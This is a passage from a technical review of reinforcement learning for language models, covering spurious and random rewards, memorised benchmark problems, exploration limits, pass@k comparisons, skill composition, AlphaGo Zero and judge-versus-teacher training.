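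When the key contains 929725, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and the policy gradient vanishes. Training is then driven mainly by a term in the objective that encourages varied output. That term alone raised accuracy to 63.4 per cent within 20 steps, before further training made the output random. So about 28 points of the gain needed no information from rewards, and a usable answer in the key added about 10.

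Those 10 points depended on the reward, but they didn't come from knowledge in the answer key. When Wang and colleagues reduced the problem to its last step, the cube root of 2,048, the answer stayed the same but accuracy reached only 65.4 per cent, about the same as with the format reward. The full problem gave the model more reasoning to vary and practise, and the reward helped it keep the versions that worked.

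A prompt can draw out much of the same ability without changing any weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model in the series, went from 51.0 to 75.4 per cent on MATH-500 when its prompt included the sail problem and a solution the model had generated itself. Training on the problem gave 79.2 per cent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reward training should at least beat prompting with worked examples before anyone credits it with better reasoning. One-example training does so, but by only about 4 points on the larger model, compared with 14 on the smaller one.

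The gains were much smaller outside the Qwen family. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem alone raised MATH-500 accuracy from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2 per cent, so a shortage of problems can't explain the smaller gains.

### Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed all information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 in their set-up.

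| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains nothing the student could learn, so the gain of 21.4 points can't have come from the judge. Rewarding the most common answer adds no outside knowledge either, since the starting model supplied the labels. The case of rewarding wrong answers is less clear. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them often reinforced largely sound reasoning.

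Training changed how often the student wrote Python. Before training, 65 per cent of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code with invented output, although it could not run code. Responses with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. Training on coin flips eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent.

Going from using code in 65 per cent of answers to using it in all of them takes $\log_2(1/0.65)$, or 0.62 bits per answer. If accuracy with code stayed at 60.9 per cent, this switch alone would add 11.5 points. That estimate would be too high if the student had been using code mainly on easier problems. But when Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

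For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the better strategy was to avoid code. The model used code in 92.2 per cent of its responses, and 39.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 61.5 per cent of the responses that used only ordinary language. Selecting the better strategy takes 3.7 bits. Switching from code to language accounted for 94 per cent of the model's improvement, averaged over the rewards that caused the switch.

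The choice between code and language doesn't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewards for wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. With correct rewards, by contrast, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language, which suggests that it was learning more than which strategy to pick.

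Models without a useful habit to amplify gained little. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards, and random or wrong rewards either failed to improve Llama models or made them worse. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-example training on ten models, it improved the Qwen models but often not the others.

### Clipping and memorised answers

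Rewards assigned by coin flip should not push a model in any particular direction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a typical answer is as likely to be penalised as rewarded, whether or not it is correct. Shao and colleagues attribute the model's drift under these rewards to clipping, the rule that stops GRPO from changing a token's probability too much on one batch.

With a typical clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside this range, GRPO ignores updates that would take the token further away and keeps those that bring it back. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02. Clipping can therefore limit only its fall, so on average its probability drifts upwards. Over many updates, the student does more of what it was already likely to do. When Shao and colleagues turned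 clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance. Their revised abstract of February 2026 says that gains from random rewards don't reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this explanation. They prove limits on the size of the clipping bias and conclude that it gives no meaningful learning signal by itself. In their account, clipping makes the student's output less varied, which doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and on QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, so the effect may not be limited to Qwen2.5-Math. But they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. In Wang and colleagues' work, a few steps of training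 towards *more* varied output also helped. Perhaps many kinds of training can move these models away from a poor default format.

The large gains may come from a flaw in the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent, although the part it was given often left out the question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On problems published after Qwen2.5 was released, the Qwen model's scores fell to 0 and 2 per cent. It had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, with their solutions.

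Random rewards could then raise the score by making the student more likely to recall those solutions. *Spurious Rewards* gives some support for this. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which came out after the models' training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by reciting stored answers, so it may have memorised methods as well as solutions.

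*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers where training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before that training and right afterwards. This test would also count newly learned answers as recall, so it can't show how much of the gain was recall.

The untrained model's score is also unusually easy to raise. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it could reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the group that ran the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Training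 for 300 steps with coin-flip rewards raised it slightly more.

To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily, until its average reward exceeded the best that the starting model had achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Because the model almost never got every decimal place right, the accurate reward measured how close each answer was instead of marking it pass or fail. This gave the model more information than a pass-or-fail reward would, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have improved with one bit per attempt.

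## Whether reward training adds abilities the starting model lacked

In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, accurate rewards raised a student's score above the best its starting model had reached in 16 attempts. The student may have gained a new ability, or 16 attempts may have been too few to reveal one the starting model already had. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a language model gives almost every answer at least a tiny probability. The practical question is whether the starting model would have succeeded within a number of attempts that developers could realistically run.

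### Successes the student never samples

Since attempts that all fail teach the student nothing, a problem contributes to a policy gradient only if the student solves it at least once. For a student that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the probability $p$ of a correct solution is one in a million per attempt, 10,000 attempts have a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one. Training will therefore almost certainly proceed as if $p$ were zero.

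A single success is rarely enough either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but a few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer will open. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better bet. When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the original games, GRPO with small groups taught it in 9 of 10 runs. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key still won most games.

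The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, estimated from the starting model before training. About 35 such groups over a whole run gave a 50% chance of learning it, 10 gave 10%, and 80 gave 90%. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The figure of 35 won't carry over to large models, since the threshold moved with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model. Still, when reward training fails to find a behaviour, the budget may simply have been too small.

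The barrier also applies more to skills than to individual problems. A run that learned to switch usually did so for all nine rules that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested. In one run, the student never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A student can therefore improve on a problem it never solved if the same skill succeeds often enough on other problems.

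### How the cost grows with the length of the answer

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove the barrier for a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is $N$ tokens long and uses a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the best possible weights separate correct tokens from incorrect ones.

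Suppose the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$. A version of policy gradient can then raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$ on average, using a number of rewards that grows as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

if we ignore logarithmic factors. A starting probability of one in a thousand is affordable. One in a trillion is not.

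The probability $\alpha$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the result for a whole set of prompts uses what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile, $Q(\varepsilon)$. It is the level that the starting model's probability of the correct response fails to exceed on a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts. If the model gives the correct response a probability of one in a million or less on the hardest 5 per cent, then $Q(0.05)$ is about one in a million. Getting the average error below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rewards that grows as

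$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left(\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\,k^N\right)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The term $k^N$ is the number of attempts needed when guessing blindly, which grows exponentially with the length of the response. For some starting models and tasks, every method that sees only final rewards needs about this many attempts. More supervised training doesn't help much in the worst case either, because lifting $Q(\varepsilon)$ above the level of blind guessing takes roughly as many labelled examples as bringing the error down to $\varepsilon$ with no rewards at all.

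With a reward for each token, the worst-case number of tries grows linearly with the length of the response instead of exponentially. If a solution has 20 steps with two options at each, and the student has no idea which option is right, it writes the whole solution correctly about once in a million attempts. If a checker confirms each step as the student writes it, the student needs at most two tries per step, or 40 in all. In the theorem, for $N$ steps with $k$ options each, the worst case falls from $k^N$ tries to $Nk$. This requires a very good checker, which must recognise whether any unfinished response can still become the correct one.

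Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu checked the result on artificial data with responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. For 4 of the 32 types of prompt, the starting model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 training steps with final rewards, those four types were still at zero, while training with rewards for each token raised their average.

Real problems are easier than the theorem assumes. The domino problem has an enormous number of correct write-ups, and the student's chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. Most tokens in a solution are also nearly certain once the student has chosen its approach, so its chance of success depends more on the number of uncertain choices than on the solution's length. If each choice has even odds, the student gets ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average and forty right about once in a trillion. The theorem's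 worst case also includes tasks where learning to solve some prompts doesn't help with the rest, as it does in the key and hammer puzzles.

### Do starting models catch up?

Researchers usually test for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ of $M$ with probability $p_i$, its expected value is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

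To estimate it, they sample $n \ge k$ attempts at a problem and count the correct ones, $c$. If $k$ of these attempts are picked at random, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems on 10 per cent of attempts, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90 per cent but lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 then rises from 10 to 45 per cent, while pass@64 falls from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

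Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in almost every test. In mathematics they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained on rewards for correct answers. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. Tests in programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

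Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its starting model at every $k$.

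Yue and colleagues conclude from this that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models. The evidence for that stronger claim is weaker. They measured the probability that the starting model assigned to the trained model's solutions, but for only two competition problems. Most of their mathematics models also trained on GSM8K and MATH, where the starting models already did well given enough attempts, so the rewards did little to encourage new abilities.

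Results at large $k$ are also unreliable when answers are easy to guess. Every answer on the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives this as the reason its gain from rewards on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3 points at $k = 8$ to 1.2 at $k = 128$. On LiveCodeBench v6, where a program has to pass a set of tests, the gain at $k = 128$ was still 5 points. The earlier *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a lead of about 10 points on the same test at every $k$ up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues saw the starting model catch up with a different reward-trained model on LiveCodeBench, so the result evidently depends on the training recipe as well as the test.

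Whether reward training adds new abilities may depend partly on how long it runs. Nvidia's ProRL project in 2025 trained a student of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It reported higher pass@k than the starting model on many tasks, including some where the starting model failed on every attempt. Long runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also from Nvidia, describes a sudden collapse in programming scores and, in other cases, a plateau with a jump in KL divergence. The researchers restarted the optimiser and replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current student. Replacing the reference model also lets the student move further from the starting model.

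These results show coverage growing, but ProRL and *AceReason-Nemotron* both started from models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the rewards may have built on what those models learned from R1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that SFT before reward training can unexpectedly limit coverage growth. Applying rewards directly to an unfinished pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while applying SFT first led to sharpening, with little gain at large $k$.

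Comparisons at small $k$, the number of attempts per problem, are weaker evidence of new abilities than they appear. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent on knowledge tasks and found that the agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. The paper interprets this as evidence of new coverage, and the agent did start to solve some previously unsolved problems. But a model would do about as well if training had only made it eight times likelier to use good strategies it already had.

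### Combining skills the student already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task where they knew exactly what the starting model could do, which nobody knows in ordinary benchmarks. They gave 25 string operations, such as removing repeated letters, invented names like func_16 and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each operation by SFT. They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for applying two operations in a row.

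The student also improved on longer chains that it had never trained on. Its accuracy rose from about 5 to 30 per cent on chains of three operations, and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four. When only single operations were rewarded, accuracy on three or more stayed near zero. SFT on the student's own correct two-step solutions never got above 2.6 per cent on chains of three. Outside information can't explain the gap between SFT and reward training, since the same kind of checker marked the same problems for both.

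Unlike in the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues, the trained student's lead over the starting model grew with more attempts on chains of five operations, from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On one or two operations, where the starting model already did well with enough attempts, the lead shrank as usual. Before training, more than half of the failures on three-step problems came from ignoring the combination of operations. After training, this mistake disappeared, and most remaining failures were errors in a single operation. The student had learned a general procedure of working out one operation and feeding the result into the next.

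Other experiments found the same kind of growth. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial grammar and rewarded the final answer. The trained model solved new problems that its starting model rarely solved even with far more attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a similar grammar and found that rewards first strengthen single steps, then join them into shortcuts that the model reuses. In mathematics, *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-weight model reached 69.4 per cent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary reward training.

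Reward training does not always teach models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found strong gains on each but no reliable gain on problems that combined them. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to training that never rewarded combining skills. That explanation applies less obviously to *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026). In its programming task, a few SFT examples that allowed no shortcut were enough to teach composition, and later reward training preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

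Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. A student may have every separate skill that a problem needs and still never put them together in a complete solution. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the string and one that adds three to its first digit. Some models also saw examples that combined the two. All then received the same reward training on combinations of two to four steps. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on new combinations:

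| SFT before the rewards | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The second model carried out each operation perfectly but learned nothing from rewards. In the third row, rewards greatly increased the share of problems the model could solve at all, as Yuan and colleagues found. In the fourth row, rewards mostly made an existing ability reliable, which is closer to what Yue and colleagues saw.

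Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception. After learning the operations separately, it also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but reward training raised its score to 47.6 per cent. According to the logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for reward training to start with. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what the rate of complete successes predicts.

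Studies disagree largely because they examine different cases. Reward training can teach a model procedures it almost never completed before, if it succeeds at simpler versions often enough for those successes to be reinforced. It doesn't teach them when no attempt during training fully succeeds.

### Learning Go without human games

The strongest evidence that rewards can create ability comes from outside language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, started with random weights and learned Go only by playing itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi too. Yuan and colleagues cite it as the best-known example of an older kind of reward training that clearly taught new skills. The network began by playing at random, so its starting ability did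 not limit what rewards could teach it.

Self-play in Go avoids the exploration barrier because every game has a winner, so even the first game between two random players contains a success to reinforce. The opponent then improves along with the player, which keeps the win rate near 50 per cent, where each result provides a full bit of information. A language model with random weights would get no such help on a mathematics problem and would never produce a correct answer to reinforce.

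The result of the game was also only a small part of what the network trained on. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, using the exact rules to follow possible continuations and the network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. The search visited promising moves more often, and the share of visits to each one became a target for the network. With $z$ for the result, $v$ for the network's prediction of it, $\pi_a$ for the search's share of visits to move $a$ and $p_a$ for the network's probability of that move, the loss was

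$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a\log p_a + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small. The middle term has the same form as distillation on token probabilities, with the search as the teacher. Because the search looked ahead, it usually played better than the network alone. Training the network to match it made the next search stronger.

The program played 4.9 million games in three days. Their results held at most one bit each, or about 0.6 megabytes in total. The searches supplied about a billion targets, one for each move at roughly 200 moves a game. Naming even one move among Go's 361 points and the option to pass can take up to 8.5 bits, so the targets could hold thousands of times as many bits as the results.

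The program computed these extra bits from the rules, its own network and earlier games, rather than getting them from a person or a stronger player. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so the program initially lacked computation rather than information. Its improvement therefore doesn't conflict with the limit on what a judge's marks can pass on. A student can get arbitrarily good at working out the consequences of what it already has. Much of mathematics can be learned this way, but not facts like the year a village was founded.

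AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a model can surpass its starting ability without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about language models that train on a single score per answer, with no search to improve on their own choices and no opponent to keep the difficulty matched to their skill.

### Depth without breadth

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on inefficiency, Ord suggests that rewards with so few bits may have produced such strong models because reward training gives great depth in the skills developers choose to train and little breadth beyond them. His examples are DeepMind's early game-playing systems. Training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another, and a system with superhuman skill at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. Pretraining on text, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects nobody had picked, so users of GPT-3 and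 GPT-4 kept finding abilities the developers hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as more of the progress comes from rewards.

Some evidence fits the view that reward training draws out abilities the starting model already had. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared many reward-trained models with their starting models and also trained some on single domains. Both the comparison and the training experiments found large gains on tasks like those in training, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish where the reasoning took a different form. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved results in mathematics, programming and science, but helped little with logic puzzles, simulation and tables. Those last three appear less in pretraining data, so rewards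 may have had less to draw out. Even in mathematics and programming, gains were much smaller on the harder tests.

Other studies found more transfer. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8 per cent, although the model remained poor at the games. Zhu and colleagues, whose short updates gave guarantees on unseen problems, tested each update on the other three domains. Nine of the 12 combinations still improved on the starting model, and mathematics transferred best. In *Gym-V* (2026), which tests models on visual tasks, training on a broad set of tasks helped with others, but training on a narrow set could do harm by teaching a default strategy that was wrong for the next task.

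*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) reports an unusually clean test on a recent model with 120 billion weights. Mehta and Chen, who both work for Surge AI, trained five separate adapters, each with rewards from one dataset. Surge AI built the datasets. The table shows some of the gains over the starting model. A harness is the software through which a model reads files and runs commands.

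| Adapter trained on | Test | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a harness used in training | 6.3 |
| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 2.1, in another harness | 1.6 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | −0.5 |
| Reading charts | Chartography, with tools | 11.2 |
| Reading charts | Chartography, without tools | 0.2 |
| Questions about documents | AutomationBench, an office-automation test | 8.0 |

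The gains of 1.6 and 0.2 and the loss of 0.5 are all within the margin of error. The chart adapter had evidently learned to measure charts with code rather than to see them better, so its gain disappeared without its tools. Some of the coding adapter's skill seems to have depended on the harness too. These effects are narrower than even Ord's examples would lead one to expect, because the subject stayed the same.

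By contrast, the document adapter had never used the office tools that AutomationBench requires, but it read the spreadsheets there more often than the starting model did, a habit that helped on both kinds of task. Its knowledge of office rules didn't improve to match, and the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent. The adapter trained on office tools gained more, 12.7 points, and broke fewer rules than before training.

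The evidence supports a weaker form of Ord's hypothesis. Gains from rewards do carry over to a new task when it calls for the same habit and the model already has the other skills it needs. Yuan and colleagues also found this: training on strings raised accuracy on three-number arithmetic puzzles from about 17 to 35 per cent, but only for a model that had already learned the basic arithmetic task. None of these experiments compares the breadth gained from rewards with the breadth gained from an equal amount of training on text, which is the comparison Ord has in mind. Developers can also broaden a model's abilities by rewarding many kinds of task at once, though the breadth still depends on someone choosing the tasks. The cross-domain study found that mixed training did at least as well as training on one domain.

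### Facts that the student doesn't know

A model can reuse a skill from one problem on the next, but it has to get each isolated fact right separately. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave three models a reward of 1 or 0 for answering factual questions without first writing out any reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B still improved from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent.

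The rewards can't have taught the models those facts, because training didn't cover them. The models had become better at recalling what they already knew. Given 256 attempts, the starting models could usually produce the same answers. Among questions that a model first got wrong, training corrected about 84 per cent of those with at least 65 right answers in 128 earlier samples, about 52 per cent of those with 9 to 16, and 6 to 13 per cent of those with none.

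The hardest training questions helped most. Questions the model hadn't answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83 per cent of the full gain. Some of the correct answers turned up during the many attempts made in training, and the rewards then reinforced them. Failing to produce an answer in 128 samples is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know it.

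On SimpleQA, a set of much more obscure questions, reward training made no meaningful difference. Llama's accuracy went from 5.4 to 4.7 per cent, and SFT and DPO did no better. The starting models were so rarely right that training had few correct answers to reinforce.

Reward training can teach a model a fact it doesn't know if the model can guess it, as it can with the year a village was founded. But if the model would produce the name of the village's founder only once in a billion attempts, no realistic amount of reward training will teach it the name, while a single sentence of text would contain it.

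## Learning from a strong model's judgments compared with its answers

A developer with access to a strong model can use it as a teacher or as a judge. For a fact such as the name of a village's founder, the teacher is clearly better. For most skills the better choice is less obvious, because the few bits of information in a judge's feedback may be enough to bring out what the student can already do.

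The experiments are easy to misread because preference training often mixes the two roles. When the student writes both answers in a pair, only the label comes from outside, but when another model writes one or both, the student also trains on that model's text. *DCRM* (2025) shows that some common preference datasets contain only answers by the starting model, while others pair answers from two different models or people. In some of the mixed datasets, nobody judges individual answers, and the preferred answer is the one from the model that ranks higher overall.

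### GPT-4 as teacher and as judge

Sharma and colleagues made an early direct comparison in 2024. They took about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations with answers by GPT-3.5, and trained a range of starting models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 per cent of the instructions, then DPO on the other 90 per cent with GPT-4 as the judge.

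They kept the SFT share small in the third case because Llama 7B had improved very little when they gave it more than 10 per cent of the SFT data. They tested the students on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. A judge compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with an older OpenAI model's answer, and the score is how often the tested model wins.

Training on GPT-4's feedback gave better results than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less than the other models. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers matched or beat training on its feedback for every starting model. The result was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. The test should have favoured feedback, since the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the test, using the same prompt.

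The third method gave the student both GPT-4's verdicts and text from GPT-3.5, the SFT teacher, while the second gave it GPT-4's text. Each pair in the third method contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the student, because pairs of two student answers had produced worse models. The verdicts on 90 per cent of the instructions contained at most about 41,000 bits of information, or 5 kilobytes.

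Sharma and colleagues then used GPT-4 to write the SFT answers, to write one answer in each preference pair and to judge the pairs. In this setup, DPO added little or nothing to SFT. GPT-4's answer presumably beat the student's in most pairs, so the labels would have carried little information. Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when the judge is better than the model that wrote the SFT answers, and that much of its apparent benefit came from datasets with weak answers.

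Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a simulation with only 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training the student on 500,000 of the teacher's answers worked better than training it on 500,000 labelled pairs of its own answers, even though the labels came from the true reward. The student rarely wrote an answer good enough to be worth reinforcing. They add that feedback could work better if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher's.

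The starting model also made a large difference. After training on GPT-4's feedback, Mistral 7B won 71.1 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons and Llama 7B won 45.0 per cent. Sharma and colleagues swapped the two preference datasets to test whether Llama's own answers caused the gap. Mistral still won 68.5 per cent when trained on Llama's pairs, while Llama won 47.6 per cent when trained on Mistral's.

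Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, found a similar difference between models of different sizes. On MT-Bench, a chat test graded out of 10, DPO raised the score of a 7-billion-weight model by 0.34 and a 1.8-billion-weight model by 0.07, but lowered the score of a 0.5-billion-weight model by 0.02. The two smaller models gained 0.60 and 0.21 when a teacher's token probabilities guided them, so they had room to improve but couldn't learn much from the preference pairs.

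This doesn't mean that people should write answers instead of judging them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who have to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, yet still prefer a detailed answer when they see it. Human judgement would then set a higher standard than human writing, which is when Sharma and colleagues found that feedback helped.

### Comparisons with newer models

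*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) comes closer to isolating the judge's contribution, because the student wrote every answer that the judge scored. The team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a student with 35 billion weights, to answer questions about long documents. The questions depended on details that the team had altered so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with a checklist of at least seven criteria.

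For SFT, a stronger model wrote the reasoning and the answer. For reward training, the student wrote its own answers, and a judge model with 397 billion parameters checked them against the list of criteria. The reward was the share of criteria met. The team tested the students on CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks and counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion.

| Training | CL-bench accuracy |
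|---|---|
| None | 13.7% |
| Rewards only | 16.9% |
| SFT on GLM-5.2's answers | 19.8% |
| SFT on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers | 22.8% |
| SFT on GLM-5.2's answers, then rewards | 24.5% |
| SFT on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers, then rewards | 24.6% |

With seven criteria, a reward has eight possible values, so it carries at most 3 bits. Rewards alone added 3.2 points, compared with 9.1 from the better teacher's text. The team suggests that the untrained student met most of a checklist too rarely for the rewards to be informative. After SFT on GLM-5.2's answers, rewards added 4.7 points and nearly closed the gap between the two teachers. On a companion test, CL-bench Life, the gap remained, with final scores of 9.1 and 13.8 per cent.

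The judge and the teachers were different models, so part of the difference may come from their abilities rather than their roles. However, a teacher's ability is a poor guide to how much its answers help. Kimi-K3 had the highest CL-bench score of the three teachers, 27.0 per cent, but SFT on its answers gave the lowest student score, 19.7 per cent. SFT on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers also raised the student's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles far from the target task, from 47.4 to 63.8. The reward training that followed lowered that score to 51.8.

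The result can go the other way when the teacher is no stronger than the student. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, used a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, in every role. The model reads a passage, such as a medical article, and writes a question about it with a reference answer. It then writes up to 32 answers to the question without seeing the passage. Finally, it uses the passage to write a set of grading criteria and scores the answers by them. DPO trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained the model by SFT on the reference answers. These are the results for the instruction-trained version:

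| Test | Before training | SFT on reference answers | DPO on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
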